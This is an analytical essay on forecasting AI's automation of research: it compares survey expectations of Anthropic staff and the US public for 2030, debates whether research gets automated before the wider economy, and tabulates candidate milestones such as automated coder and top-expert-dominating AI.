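*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares what Anthropic's staff and the American public expect from AI by 2030. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while US workers expected 28%, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. Over half of the staff expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers.

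The question was about working hours, according to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), so the answers are more useful for estimating speed than a count of tasks. If AI eliminated 75% of a person's hours, she would finish the same work 4 times as fast, while eliminating 28% would make her 1.4 times as fast. These are upper limits, since AI takes time too and someone usually has to check its results.

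Respondents also disagreed about how much time AI saves on tasks it can help with. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. In the report, an economic model using each group's answers gave a median forecast for US economic growth in 2030 of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to the difference. A milestone that measures only the share of work AI can do therefore leaves out much of what people disagree about.

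Anthropic's staff use AI more than most people, but they also work for a company that sells it, and they don't all do research. Their expectations are therefore weak evidence about when AI will automate research. They are more useful for showing how differently people think about tasks and jobs. Staff apparently expect AI to take over most of their current work without taking their jobs, at least at first, because 95% expected Anthropic to employ more people a year later.

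The public's answers fit Karnofsky's order of events better than the usual one. In August, 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 5% of workers expected it to do at least 80% of their own work. But an AI with a few exceptional skills could make one great discovery and still be unable to do a scientist's job.

### The case for dating the whole job

Despite its faults, the question about the occupation "AI researcher" may predict research speed better than the question about all tasks. If respondents think of tasks as short and well specified, their date of 2042 is an estimate of when machines will be able to fix any bug, run any standard experiment and write up any result. We can infer little from it about when a machine could spend a year on a vague problem, abandon a favourite idea after six months, or notice that everyone has been measuring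 the wrong thing. Anyone forecasting when the whole job will be automated has to account for these abilities.

There is some evidence that this work is much harder to automate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with records of AI performance inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the research tasks AI completes there are much shorter than benchmark trends predict. The length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 had forecast. Naam argues that benchmarks need tasks that a program can grade, while real work is seldom so clearly defined.

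RE-Bench is a set of seven machine learning problems, scored so that 1 matches human experts. According to Epoch AI, an AI model had scored 1.13 on most of these problems by the end of 2025. But the problems have clear feedback and few things going on at once, unlike research in a code base of millions of lines, so a high score doesn't show that AI can automate research.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, models the harder part of research separately. His simulated researchers need to know whether a small experiment will work at full scale, which they can learn by trying, and whether their measurements reflect what they really want, which is much harder to check. The model is based on the one from the AI Futures Project. If both kinds of judgement improve equally fast, top-expert-dominating AI arrives in June 2027. If the second improves at a sixth of the speed, it arrives in February 2029.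 He chose that speed himself, so the dates are only an illustration. But they show that a single weak skill can delay the milestone by 20 months, even when AI is improving quickly at everything else.

This supports forecasting when AI could do the job of AI researcher, but not when it could do *all* occupations, since a machine that can replace every researcher may still be bad at surgery. Even the researcher's job has parts that hardly affect the pace of research, such as giving talks and sitting on hiring committees. A machine that couldn't do these might be able to run a laboratory without meeting the survey's definition. Automation of the whole job is also a late sign of faster research, since Anthropic seems to have doubled its pace before AI could replace its researchers.

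### Whether research is automated early or late

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, and Matthew Barnett doubt that AI will automate research far ahead of the rest of the economy. Researchers need a wide range of abilities, such as planning over months, working with colleagues, learning unfamiliar tools and judging conflicting evidence. An AI that had them all could do many other jobs too. On this view, by the time AI replaces researchers, it should also be replacing accountants, managers and designers.

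AI can practise programming in a laboratory, where a computer checks the result, but it may learn to handle patients, customers or building sites only by working with them. ronbodkin quotes the writer Tom Reed, who thinks that superintelligence in most fields outside coding needs data that can only come from using AI throughout the economy. If AI research also requires those broader skills, companies will have to sell AI to the rest of the economy before it can take over research.

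The people who expect automated research soonest have also underestimated how fast AI spreads. Epoch AI examined the forecasts of 421 people, half of whom expected the all-tasks milestone by 2030. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was about $30 billion. Commercial use is therefore not lagging in the way we would expect if AI automated research first and everything else later. However, revenue doesn't measure how broad AI's abilities are, since companies can earn a lot from a few uses, such as coding.

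One reply is that AI research needs fewer abilities than Erdil and Barnett suppose, because it is mostly computer work with results that are easy to measure. Scott Alexander adds in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, that AI companies have made machine learning research one of their main training goals, so they don't have to wait for research skills to appear as a by-product of training AI for office work.

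Another reply is that the abilities will arrive together, but companies will not all use them at the same time. Alexander gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. His median estimate is that AI will take ten more years to do half of those jobs, because of regulation and the work of fitting it into each firm. But he expects AI to surpass the greatest human geniuses in most fields about four years after it can do ordinary knowledge work. If he is right, AI will be making discoveries beyond human ability while many offices still rely on people to do the work. The exact numbers are guesses, but the order is plausible, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research long before a hospital can buy it.

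The replies seem stronger for AI research, but Erdil and Barnett's argument has more force for science as a whole, which depends on laboratories, suppliers and patients, and therefore on many of the abilities that the rest of the economy needs. A forecaster of research speed doesn't have to settle the dispute before choosing a milestone. If Erdil and Barnett are right, machines will reach research milestones at about the same time as broader ones, so a forecaster who watches research loses little, but if they are wrong, the broader milestones could come years too late to be useful.

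### The milestones compared

A milestone can be misleading if it comes late because of something research doesn't need, or if it leaves out something that determines research speed.

| Milestone | What it measures | What could delay it without slowing research | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | Whether machines can do the last remaining task | A task no laboratory needs, such as fitting a bathroom | Long, vague work, if respondents think of short tasks |
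| All occupations | Whether machines can do the last remaining job | Surgery, or answers that count slow adoption | Any speed-up before the last job |
| The occupation "AI researcher" | Whether machines do the whole job better and more cheaply | Talks, hiring committees and other side duties | Gains from partial automation, and other sciences |
| PASTA | Whether AI can automate progress in science and technology | Slow progress in a single science, if PASTA has to cover them all | How early AI research may speed up on its own |
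| Automated coder | Whether AI without engineers is worth more than engineers without AI | Rare coding tasks that people can do quickly | Choice of experiments, and computing power |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Whether AI alone is worth more than the best researchers without AI | AI that helps people enormously but works badly alone | What people still add, and computing power |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Whether AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Weakness in law or another unrelated field | Large speed-ups in AI research before then |
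| 99% of AI research automated | The share of research work AI can do | Unimportant work that people still do in parallel | How long the last 1% takes |
| Complete handoff | Whether people have left the research process | A brief human approval that companies keep for safety | Speed-ups while people still make a few decisions |
| Threefold acceleration | The pace of progress itself | Nothing, if the measurement is accurate | The cause, and any advance warning |
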